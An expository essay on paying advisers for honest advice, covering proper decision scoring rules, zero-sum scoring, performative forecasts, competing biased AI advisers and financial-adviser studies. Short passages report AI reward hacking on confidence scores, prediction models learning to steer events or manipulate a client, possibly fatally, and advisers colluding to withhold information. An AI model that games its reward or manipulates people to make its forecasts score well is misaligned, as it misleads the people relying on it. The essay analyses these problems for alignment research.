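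Let *V* be the adviser's expected pay for recommending an action and forecasting its outcome honestly. An action with higher expected utility must have at least as high a *V* as one with lower expected utility, or the adviser would sometimes recommend the worse one. For any action, there is a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes with the same expected utility. If the gamble's chance of the best outcome rises slightly, its *V* must be at least the action's, and if the chance falls slightly, its *V* must be at most the action's. *V* is a convex function of this chance, so it has no jumps, and the gamble and the action must have the same *V*. This holds for every action with that expected utility, so *V* can depend only on expected utility, leaving aside actions that are certain to give the best or worst outcome.

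The client therefore can't reward the adviser for getting anything else about the forecast right. Suppose the recommended investment is equally likely to give the client a utility of 0 or 100, but the adviser forecasts a 0.8 chance of 50 and a 0.1 chance each of 0 and 100. This false forecast is a mixture of the true gamble, with weight 0.2, and a certain 50, with weight 0.8. All three distributions have an expected utility of 50, so they have the same *V*.

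If the false forecast happened to be correct, it would earn *V*. That figure is a weighted average of what the forecast earns when the truth is the gamble and when the truth is a certain 50. Neither amount can exceed *V*, because an honest forecast is best in both cases, so both must equal *V* for the average to be *V*. The adviser therefore loses nothing by presenting a coin toss as a fairly safe investment. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem applies to every false forecast that gets the expected utility right without ruling out anything that can happen.

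The last step concerns how pay varies with the result. Fix a forecast with an expected utility of 50 and plot the adviser's pay against the utility the client actually gets. By the previous step, the forecast earns *V* on average under any gamble with an expected utility of 50. So if we take one point on the graph to the left of 50 and another to the right, the line joining them must have height *V* at 50. This can be true of every such pair only if all the points lie on a single straight line. The line can't slope downwards either, since the adviser would then profit from recommending bad actions. Every proper rule therefore has the form

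pay = *fy* − *g*,

where *y* is the client's utility, *f* is zero or more, and both *f* and *g* depend on the expected utility that the adviser reports. In effect, the adviser buys *f* shares in the client's outcome for a total price of *g*.

There are two ways around the theorem. If the client has private evidence, the adviser can earn an ordinary score for predicting it, because no recommendation can change that evidence. The theorem also assumes that the client maximizes expected utility. Chen and colleagues show more generally that some rule leads the adviser to recommend the client's favourite action if and only if a suitable convex function of the outcome probabilities ranks actions as the client does. Expected utility is linear in those probabilities, so it is convex but not strictly convex. If the function is strictly convex, the client can also reward an accurate forecast of the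 whole distribution. The quadratic score in the first example would be ideal for a client who valued predictability above everything else.

### A menu of shares

Suppose a client cares only about expected dollars, and each share pays the adviser 1% of the client's gain. The adviser gets the first share free and can buy up to four more, for $20, $40, $60 and $80. The figures below are the adviser's expected profit for three possible recommendations.

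| Shares held | Total price | Expected gain $3,000 | Expected gain $5,000 | Expected gain $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $30 | $50 | $90 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 | $80 | $160 |
| 3 | $60 | $30 | $90 | $210 |
| 4 | $120 | $0 | $80 | $240 |
| 5 | $200 | −$50 | $50 | $250 |

Recommending a better action raises the adviser's profit, however many shares the adviser holds. The client can then use the number of shares to estimate how good the action is. If the adviser expects the client to gain $5,000, a share is worth $50, so the adviser buys at $20 and $40 but not at $60. A client who sees the adviser holding three shares can infer an expected gain between $4,000 and $6,000.

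The prices have to rise because if every share cost $50, the adviser would buy all of them or none, and the client would learn only whether the expected gain was above $5,000. The adviser gets one share free because an adviser with no shares wouldn't care which action the client took.

Smaller steps reveal the expected gain more precisely, and a continuous price schedule reveals it exactly. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derive a rule that pays 2*Uy* − *U*² to an adviser who reports an expected utility of *U*, where *y* is the utility that results. The adviser in effect buys 2*U* shares for *U*², with each further share costing half the number already held. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this becomes the rule that pays 2*r* − *r*² for success and −*r*² for failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper decision scoring rule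 is equivalent to some price schedule of this kind, and that the prices can't depend on which action the adviser recommends.

The same description explains the confidence reward hacking that Tan and colleagues observed. When training weights the quadratic score twice as heavily as correctness, a model that states zero confidence earns −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so in effect it holds minus one share in its own answer.

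Scoring advice therefore leads back to giving the adviser a share of the outcome, which brings problems of risk and effort. A menu also gets the adviser to report the expected value of the recommended action honestly, but it adds no incentive to explain that estimate or to mention a small chance of ruin already included in it. A client who wants to insure against ruin can pay for that information only by making insurance part of the decision. The adviser then recommends an investment and an insurance policy together and holds shares in the combined result.

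Shares also require someone to measure the result. Hudson objects that the client's utility function is often hard to write down, and that some outcomes might change the client's utility or their ability to report it honestly. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies a related danger in paid advice that passes through language models. If the model that judges whether the advice worked has also read the adviser's report, a persuasive report can influence its judgment.

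Let γ be how much more honest advice earns than any alternative when the judge is independent, *D* the most that the adviser could gain from the client's decision itself, and *L* the range of possible payments. Let ε be the most that the report can shift the probability of any set of verdicts. Della Penna proves that honesty remains the adviser's best choice if

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Suppose payments range from $0 to $100, the report can shift the verdict by five percentage points, and the adviser has a $20 interest in the decision. Honest advice must then earn at least $30 more than any alternative, $20 to offset that interest and $10 to offset the report's influence on the verdict. If it earns only $25 more, doubling all payments is enough, because the difference rises to $50 and the requirement only to $40. But if it earns only $8 more, no pay increase can guarantee honesty, because every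 $8 added to the difference adds $10 to the requirement. The client then needs a judge who relies on evidence the adviser didn't write, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

### Several advisers

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several advisers, any of whom might know something that would change the decision. Each adviser's pay must then be a proper decision scoring rule, so no adviser may *short-sell* the client's project, that is, take a position that pays off if the project does badly. In an ordinary prediction market, a sceptic makes money by short-selling, and everyone else learns what the sceptic knows from the falling price. But when the client acts on the price, a sceptic with a short position gains if the client goes ahead and the project fails.

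The client also cannot pay advisers according to how far they change the client's mind. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility once the client has acted on them must earn the adviser the same amount, even if one reverses the client's decision and the other leaves it unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each adviser's number of shares in advance, according to how much the client would pay to learn what that adviser knows.

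Payment is easier to design for an adviser who can't affect the client's choice. If the client always follows one adviser's recommendation, they can pay a second adviser to forecast the result, using an ordinary quadratic score. The client can then learn about risks that the first adviser has no incentive to describe.

Hudson's solution needs at least two advisers but no utility function. Each adviser forecasts the result of every action. The client believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Each adviser is paid their own score for the chosen action minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments add up to zero. The figures below are for Othman and Sandholm's example, where the better action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the worse with probability 0.25. The second adviser is honest in all of them.

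| First adviser's report | Action taken | First adviser's score | Second adviser's score | First adviser's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Better | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Gives the better action a 0.2 chance | Better | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Gives the worse action a 0.9 chance | Worse | −1.75 | −0.56 | −1.19 |

An adviser gains nothing by steering the client towards a predictable action, because doing so raises the rival's score just as much. An agreement to lie would not last either, because each adviser would gain by breaking it. If both gave the better action a 0.2 chance, both would earn 0, and either could earn 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best action and all advisers forecast it honestly, and that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. For the actions the client rejects,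 honesty is only one of several equally good choices for an adviser. The client can make it strictly better by randomizing a little among the actions they would find acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

These theorems avoid Oesterheld and Conitzer's restrictions by assuming that all advisers know the same facts. If one adviser knows more, they can again have an incentive to withhold information, so that the client acts on a rival's mistake. Suppose the client averages two advisers' forecasts, which Hudson shows also works when both are equally informed, and the second adviser wrongly gives the worse action a 0.6 chance. If the first adviser honestly says 0.25, the average is 0.425, the client takes the better action, and both advisers earn 0. If the first adviser says 0.41 instead, the average is 0.505 and the client takes the worse action. The first adviser then expects to earn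 about 0.20, because their forecast is less wrong than the rival's.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded the networks for influencing the choice as well as for accuracy. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the simulated client took, but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the client's utility stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and utility kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that networks had already learned. The version that compared two different predictions from the same network removed it faster than training that only dropped the reward for influence.

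### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect events even if the client who paid for it never makes a decision. Predictions of inflation change what people buy, and a prediction that a patient will die may change how doctors treat them. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect the events they predict, as McCarthy explicitly did in 1956.

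Suppose a widely read adviser forecasts a probability *r* that a small fund will close within a year. Investors withdraw money in response, so the true probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5*r*. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*. Under the quadratic rule, the adviser's expected score for this forecast is 0.76. If the adviser instead says the fund is certain to close, the true probability rises to 0.8 and the expected score rises to 0.80. The adviser therefore scores higher by giving a false forecast that also makes the fund more likely to close. The inaccuracy lowers the expected score by 0.04, but moving the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the outcome more predictable, which raises the score by 0.08.

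In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that the reports with the highest expected scores generally don't match the adviser's beliefs. For events with two outcomes, they prove that some rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. The distortion depends on the slope of the rule's convex curve *G* divided by the rate at which that slope changes. For the curve *e*^(*Kr*), this ratio is 1/*K*, and the best report about the fund is 0.6 + 1/*K*. With *K* = 20, the adviser reports 0.65, and the resulting probability is 0.625.

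The drawback is that the penalty for a small error is then about nine million times larger at a forecast of 0.9 than at 0.1, so the rule gives almost no incentive to forecast unlikely events carefully. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with more than two outcomes, no rule can bring the best reports arbitrarily close to fixed points in this way. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of two-outcome rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

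Hudson is concerned with AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to systems that act. A model trained on past events can't raise its training score by influencing them. But it might still learn to search for whichever forecast will score best, and then influence events once people act on its forecasts. Developers who keep the models with the best records in live use would also favour those that make events more predictable. In the worst case, this could favour models that cause deaths, because, as Hudson notes, a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

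If a forecast affects events only through the client's response, the client can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. A forecast then can't change the result of a given response. It can still affect which response the client chooses, but zero-sum scoring removes the forecaster's gain from influencing that choice. The responses have to be specific enough for this to work. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecaster can still predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal, and so lead them to order something cheap that proves the forecast right.

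## Several advisers whose biases cancel out

Zero-sum scoring keeps two forecasters honest because the client designs their pay. Most people can't design their advisers' pay, but they can consult several advisers with different biases. Together, these advisers might tell a person what one well-aligned adviser would, even if none of them has the right objective.

A single misaligned adviser may offer very little. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a person who guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions. The adviser knows the answers and wants the person to guess "yes" as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the adviser's best policy removes at most half of the person's expected mistakes. An unaided person can expect to get at least half the answers right, so the advice multiplies their expected score by at most 3/2. If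 the facts are independent, the person gains nothing, just as the client gained nothing from the 60% policy. Related facts help because a message about one also reveals something about the others. In an example with six related facts, the expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of about 1.26, so the largest possible factor lies between 1.26 and 1.5.

### A seller and a critic

Suppose the client in the running example hears from a seller who earns 1 on a sale and a critic who loses 1 on a sale, and each commits to a disclosure policy. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, analyse the same problem, framed as a trial with a prosecutor and a defence attorney, and show that full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

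This happens because an adviser can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. Under the 60% policy, the client buys at a posterior of 0.5. The critic would then reveal the state, because the client would buy in only half of those cases. The same applies at any posterior from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. Between 0 and 0.5 the client doesn't buy, so the seller gains by revealing more. One of them therefore has a reason to reveal more until the client is certain of the state.

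Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, with two or more advisers, a set of posterior beliefs can arise in equilibrium exactly when no adviser would gain by revealing more at any of them. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even if every adviser dislikes it, because when two advisers both reveal everything, neither can hide anything by stopping. The existence of an honest equilibrium is therefore weak reassurance, and the person needs to know whether worse ones exist. For example, when two sellers earn the same commission, the 60% policy is still an equilibrium.

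Worse equilibria disappear if the payoffs of some group of advisers always add up to zero and at least one adviser in that group has a value function that isn't a straight line between any two states. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) likewise finds that such advisers typically reveal the state in every equilibrium.

Advisers can still withhold information to protect an interest they share. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a trial depends on whether the CIA obtained a confession legally, and both attorneys want to keep the CIA's methods from terrorists. If that concern has a weight of 16 in their model, then in the least informative equilibrium the judge ends up assigning a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75 to the confession being legal. The judge, whose initial probability was 0.3, decides correctly 75% of the time, compared with 70% if either attorney acts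 alone.

Competition can even make the client worse off. Suppose two identical advisers want the client to learn an important fact but not a minor one. A single adviser would reveal the important fact. With two, there is an equilibrium in which both reveal only the minor fact. Neither can take it back, and once the client knows it, neither gains by revealing the important one. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's numerical example, the client's payoff is then 0.51 instead of about 1.01.

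These results assume that information is free, that every adviser can reveal anything the others can, and that the client can absorb it all, so nobody can hide a fact among useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each adviser can disclose only the quality of its own proposal. Disclosure increases with the number of advisers, but becomes full only as that number grows without limit. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found in a laboratory experiment that two competing advisers revealed more in total than one.

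### Biases that average to zero

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, point out that the straight-line condition fails whenever there are more states than actions, as there usually are. They use a different condition, which concerns the advisers' average. Let *u* be the person's utility and *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ the advisers' utilities, all of which depend on the person's action and the state. The condition requires weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ that are zero or more and add up to 1, and a constant *k*, such that

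|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ + *k* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The error ε can be small even if every single adviser is badly misaligned.

The motivating example is a doctor who consults medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Suppose there are three drugs, each right for a third of patients. Each model gets 1 point when the patient receives the right drug, plus 1.5 points when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

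| What the doctor learns | Doctor's payoff | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and prescribes drug A | 0.33 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| The right drug for each patient | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the doctor prescribes drug A when uninformed, model A would say nothing if it were the only adviser. But every prescription gives exactly one model the extra 1.5, so the models' average payoff is always the doctor's payoff plus 0.5. If the doctor gets less than 1, the average is below 1.5, so at least one model gets less than 1.5. That model would gain by telling the doctor everything, and the doctor would act on the truth whichever model supplied it.

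The biases cancel only because each model's objective also includes the patient's welfare. If the objectives included only sales, their average would be 0.5 for every prescription, whether or not the drug was right, and the condition would fail.

The cancellation also depends on the available actions. If the doctor also has the option to prescribe nothing, the models gain an average of 0.5 from any prescription, and no choice of weights removes this gain. The smallest possible ε is then 0.25. The actual harm may be less than this value implies, since each model has a reason to reveal when a rival's drug is unnecessary.

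### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main results that hold in every Nash equilibrium, that is, whenever no adviser would gain if it alone changed its policy.

| What the person does | Further assumption | Most the person can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the advisers and responds optimally | One aligned adviser could lead the person to the best action | 2ε |
| Reports honest estimates and chooses somewhat randomly | The person's information and the advisers' overlap | 2ε plus two further terms |
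| Compares the advisers and uses only the most helpful one | None | 2ε |

The argument about the doctor proves the result for a person who consults every adviser. The result includes ε twice for the same reason that the bound for an approximate share included *e* twice. The benchmark is what the person would get from one perfectly aligned adviser.

The result for a less rational person uses a stricter benchmark, the utility the person would get if they knew everything both sides know. In each round, the person tells every adviser how good each option currently looks. At the end they choose at random, favouring the options that look better. The result assumes that knowing one side's information makes the other side's less useful, as when both have seen noisy versions of the same test. One of the further terms accounts for the utility lost by choosing at random. The other shrinks very slowly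 as the conversation gets longer. By the paper's formula, with three options and utilities between 0 and 1, keeping it below 0.1 takes more than 10¹⁶ rounds.

These assumptions about information are unnecessary when the person picks a single adviser. If an equilibrium left the person much worse off than a perfectly aligned adviser would, some adviser would have a reason to offer what the aligned one would, because that offer would win the person's custom. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also has the person pick one adviser, and finds that two advisers are enough for full information. Collina and colleagues explain that this result relies on each adviser having some chance of being perfectly aligned.

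Consulting several advisers may not help if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence attorney's. Each attorney chooses the policy that would be best if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney makes half of the guilty defendants look the same as the innocent ones. After hearing both attorneys, the judge is right two thirds of the time, the same as if the judge convicted everyone.

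### Tests with language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of misaligned models matches a person's judgments more closely than the best single model does. In the ethics test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the person and scored actions in 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset from 0 to 100, under a prompt to use common sense. The same model also served as 100 advisers, using reworded versions of that prompt. In the film test, the target was the average human rating in the MovieLens dataset, and the advisers were 100 variants of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

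With all 100 advisers, the best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 reduced the MovieLens improvement only to 71%. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single adviser. The combinations used about 18 advisers for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. The results were similar when the advisers had distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

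They also used OpinionQA, a set of US opinion polls with answers from people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four topics, the best combination of models with non-negative weights matched the person's answers better than any single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These tests support the condition only loosely, because the theorems require the error to be small for every action and state, while the experiments measured the average error. In the ETHICS test, the same model also served as both the person and the advisers.

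The researchers tested the equilibrium predictions by simulating small markets of up to five or six advisers, with two invented tables of utilities and one based on MovieLens. The person chose one adviser, and the others could win the person over with a more useful policy. In one invented table, each of three states has its own best option, worth 0.92 to the person, and a safe option is worth 0.78 in every state. Three of the advisers each like the person's best option in a different state. In the other two states, they prefer the safe option to the person's best one. If the states are equally likely and no policy randomizes, one of these advisers alone would reveal only the state where it likes the person's best option, giving the person 0.827 on average. A rival can win the person over only by revealing a second state, which raises the average to 0.873. Another then gains by revealing all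 three, and the person gets 0.92.

In the simulations, the person's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, but sometimes equalled it. Adding a second adviser significantly raised the person's utility in most cases.

### Biases that every provider shares

No weighting can cancel a bias that all the advisers share. If every adviser cares equally about the client and earns the same commission on any sale, the weighted average of their objectives still includes the whole commission.

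Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also arise by accident, if every developer tries to match the person's utility but makes random errors. By their formula, with 10 actions, 100 states and utilities between 0 and 1, about 2,120 models are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.05. The errors must also be independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, averaging any number of models reduces the typical error by at most 13%.

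Existing models' errors seem to be substantially correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These correlations partly reflect luck, because an unexpected outcome makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

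Shared preferences break the theorems, but shared mistakes about facts don't, since an aligned adviser with the same information would make them too. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) comes closer to measuring shared preferences, and finds that most pairs of models lean the same way across a range of opinion questions, especially if they belong to the same family.

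### Collusion, private knowledge and the person's judgement

Side payments can undo the cancellation. Suppose a seller gets the client's payoff plus 4 per sale, and a critic gets the client's payoff minus 1 per sale. With weights of 1/5 and 4/5, their biases cancel, so competition gives the client the full payoff of 1. The seller then expects 2.2 and the critic 0.7. Under the 60% policy, the seller would expect 3.1 and the critic 0.1. The seller can therefore pay the critic 0.7 to keep quiet. Both end up better off, with 2.4 and 0.8, but the client's payoff falls to 0.7. No such deal is available to the three medical models, because their combined payoff is highest when the doctor learns everything.

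Competition also can't reveal a fact that only one adviser knows. If only model A has data on drug A's side effects, its rivals can't disclose them. The theorems assume that all advisers have the same information, whereas *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) models advisers who each see a different part of the state.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, allow for private information by guaranteeing only what an aligned adviser could achieve with the knowledge all providers share. They also extend the theory to many users with different preferences. A similar condition protects every user if providers can tailor a model to each one, but it allows an equilibrium in which providers reveal almost nothing if each must offer everyone the same model. A provider may withhold information to prevent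 some users from doing something it dislikes, which also deprives all the other users of that information.

The guarantees also require the advisers to commit to their policies, and the person to know each policy and draw the right conclusions from it. Picking the single best adviser is easier, because the person only has to judge which one helps most on average. If those judgements can be wrong by up to *m* in either direction, the same proof shows that the loss is at most the larger of 2ε and 2*m*. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a person whose judgements can be off by 0.1 could therefore lose up to 0.2 even if the advisers' biases cancelled perfectly.

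## How financial advisers are paid and what their clients get

Economists have tested how pay affects advice mainly by studying financial advisers, because fee schedules and sales records often show what an adviser stood to gain from each recommendation. Most of these advisers' pay depends little, if at all, on how well the client does, and many earn more from some products than from others.

### Four ways to pay an adviser

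A *sales commission* is usually paid by the company whose product the adviser sells. The adviser may receive it once, at the sale, or regularly while the client keeps the product. A regular commission of this kind is called a *trailer fee*. Other advisers charge a *percentage of assets*, a yearly fee based on the value of the client's account. Clients pay a *flat or hourly fee* whatever they decide, and a *performance fee* is a percentage of their gains.

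Suppose a client has $100,000 and can either invest it or pay off a mortgage. The figures below are the adviser's first-year pay.

| Form of pay | Client pays off the mortgage | Investment gains 10% | Investment loses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of 5% | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% of assets at the end of the year | $0 | $1,100 | $900 |
| Flat fee | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% of gains | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

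The commission doesn't depend on the client's outcome. A fee of 1% of assets does, but only slightly, since a $20,000 difference to the client changes the fee by $200. The fee also rewards the adviser for bringing money into the account. An adviser who recommends using $100,000 to pay off the mortgage instead of investing it gives up about $1,000, and a 1% share in the client's outcome would make up for that only if investing would lose the whole $100,000. Raising the percentage doesn't help, because the share and the reward for bringing in money rise in the same proportion. A percentage fee therefore suits a choice between two investments better than the choice of whether to invest.

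A flat fee doesn't depend on the client's outcome either, and an hourly fee also gives the adviser a reason to take longer. A performance fee depends most on the outcome, but like any share of gains that leaves out losses, it gives the adviser a reason to take more risk.

### What advisers on commission recommend

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2010), Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to advisers in the Boston area, most of whom earned commissions. Each visitor claimed to have about $50,000 or $100,000 to invest and brought one of four portfolios. One had 30% in a fund tracking an industry that had just done well, and another had 30% in the shares of the visitor's employer. A third consisted of certificates of deposit. The fourth was already a cheap, diversified mix of bonds and index funds (funds that track a whole market instead of paying a manager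 to pick investments).

The advisers suggested actively managed funds in nearly half of the visits and index funds in only 7.5%. They broadly supported the visitors who were chasing past returns and encouraged those with the cheap, diversified portfolio to switch to actively managed funds. When they mentioned fees, they tended to play them down.

Commissions don't explain why advisers in this study did little to encourage clients to sell their employer's shares, since selling would have reduced the client's risk and earned the adviser fees. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that criticizing a client's employer might have made advisers less credible. The study also included very few advisers who charged by the visit, who usually serve richer clients, so it can't show whether a different form of pay would have produced better advice.

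*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) used the same method on life insurance agents in India. Term insurance pays out only if the holder dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. The paper calculates that a term policy plus a savings account can be worth over six times as much to the client as a whole life policy. Agents earn far more on whole life policies because the premiums are much higher and the commission is usually a larger percentage of them. In 60 pilot visits by people who needed term insurance, agents recommended it only 9% of the time.

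Anagol and colleagues then varied what the visitors needed and what they said they wanted. The agents responded as strongly to a visitor's mistaken belief as to the visitor's real needs, even when correcting the mistake would have earned them a higher commission. Agents earn a commission only if they complete a sale, and contradicting a client can lose the sale. They gave worse advice to visitors who seemed to know less about insurance, and better advice to those who said they had already spoken to another agent.

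In the US, competition also seems to affect whether commissions lead to misconduct. In *Do Commissions Cause Investment Adviser Misconduct?*, Patel studied advisers whose pay changed because their firms merged. The chance to earn commissions made misconduct more likely overall but reduced misconduct claims in regions with more competition.

The visits show what advisers recommend but not what real clients buy. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, examined purchases of reverse convertibles, bonds that pay fixed interest but may repay the investor in a company's shares if their price falls. Banks often issue two that are identical except for the interest rate and the broker's fee. On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two at the same price, both linked to Microsoft's shares. One paid 11.25% interest and carried a 2.15% broker's fee, while the other paid 9% and carried a 3.09% fee.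 Clients bought more than ten times as much of the one that paid 9%.

Someone who put $10,000 into the worse bond lost $225 in interest, and the broker gained an extra $94. To have no reason to recommend the worse bond, the broker would have needed a share of about 42% in the client's outcome in addition to the commission. Across all such pairs in Egan's data, the worse bond paid brokers 1.12 percentage points more on average and lowered the client's risk-adjusted return by 1.60 points, which implies a share of 70%. No client would give an adviser that much, so equalizing the fees is more practical.

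When both versions of a bond were on sale, clients as a whole bought 16% more of the worse one. These clients were not inexperienced savers, and *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan 2019), the published version of the study, notes that the typical buyers are wealthy. Egan's model implies that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise risk-adjusted returns by 0.80 percentage points, though clients would still overlook some of the better bonds because searching takes time.

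The pattern extends to the much larger market for variable annuities, retirement products in which Americans hold over $2 trillion. Brokers can earn commissions of 10% or more for selling them. Egan, Ge and Tang found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

### When the same adviser's pay changes

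An adviser may sell more of a fund that pays them more because they think it is better, or because they attract clients who already want it. The best evidence that the pay itself matters comes from a Spanish investment firm whose advisers received a share of each fund's management fee. For historical reasons, that share differed between advisers and between funds until January 2018, when the firm made it equal in response to new EU rules. The change raised some advisers' pay on some funds and lowered it on others.

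In *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives on Clients' Investments*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2020) followed each client's holdings of each fund from 2015 to 2020. They controlled for anything that affected all holders of a fund, or all of one client's investments, in a given month. When an adviser's fee from a fund rose by 10%, existing clients held 4.9% more of it. The effect was about three times as large among new clients. Clients whose advisers' pay didn't change showed no such shift.

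Advisers mostly influenced where clients put new money and did not get them to move existing investments. Their influence was stronger on clients who knew less about finance and on those with closer ties to their adviser. Long relationships therefore did little to protect clients from bad advice, although an adviser who expects to keep a client for years might seem to have more to lose by giving it.

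Battiston and colleagues estimate that distorted advice reduced the average client's utility by 6% to 9% before 2018, and that the reform removed between a fifth and a half of this loss. These figures depend on a model of how clients weigh risk against return. The reform could not remove the whole conflict of interest, because the same percentage of each fund's management fee still pays more on funds with higher fees.

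Law can also change an adviser's incentives without changing their pay. A *fiduciary duty* obliges advisers to put the client's interests first, which in effect adds a penalty for bad recommendations. In the running example, an adviser paid only by commission stops recommending an unsuitable product once the expected penalty for recommending it exceeds the commission.

US states differ in whether their common law imposes a fiduciary duty on everyone who sells annuities. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to study sales of deferred annuities, which turn savings into income at a later date. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 on $100,000. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

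Bhattacharya and colleagues find that the duty raised firms' fixed costs and also made low-quality advice more expensive to give, so legal costs alone don't explain the fall in entry. In their simulations, stricter versions of the duty improved advice further.

### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Advisers who invest their own money keep all the gains and bear all the losses. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) could therefore use advisers' personal portfolios to test whether better incentives would improve their advice. Their data came from two Canadian firms and covered almost 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers from 1999 to 2013.

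The advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as their clients. Both groups bought funds that had recently done well and overwhelmingly preferred active management. Annual fund expenses averaged 2.43% in the advisers' portfolios and 2.36% in the clients'. After fees and adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than the market benchmarks.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers strongly influenced their clients, even after accounting for the possibility that clients had chosen advisers who thought as they did. To separate the adviser's influence from the client's own habits, they used cases in which an adviser died, retired or resigned, because the firm then usually transferred all of that adviser's clients to someone else. Clients of advisers whose personal returns were in the bottom tenth earned 1.2 percentage points a year less than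 clients of advisers in the top tenth.

The advisers were not holding bad portfolios just to reassure their clients. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it, and most advisers kept investing the same way after leaving the industry. The average adviser would also have done better by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

This seriously limits what any objective can achieve. A share in the outcome leads an adviser to say what they believe will help the client, and these advisers believed in expensive funds. It doesn't ensure that they will learn better either, since these advisers received the full returns on their own investments and still hadn't learned. But mistaken beliefs can't explain all bad advice. No view of the stock market justifies choosing JPMorgan's 9% bond over an otherwise identical bond that paid 11.25%.

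The pay may also have contributed to the mistaken beliefs. *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice* (Chen, 2017) describes an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which advisers recommended one of three gambles to a client who didn't know the odds. Some advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending the riskiest gamble, which few people would want. More than half of them recommended it, compared with almost none of the advisers who weren't offered a bonus.

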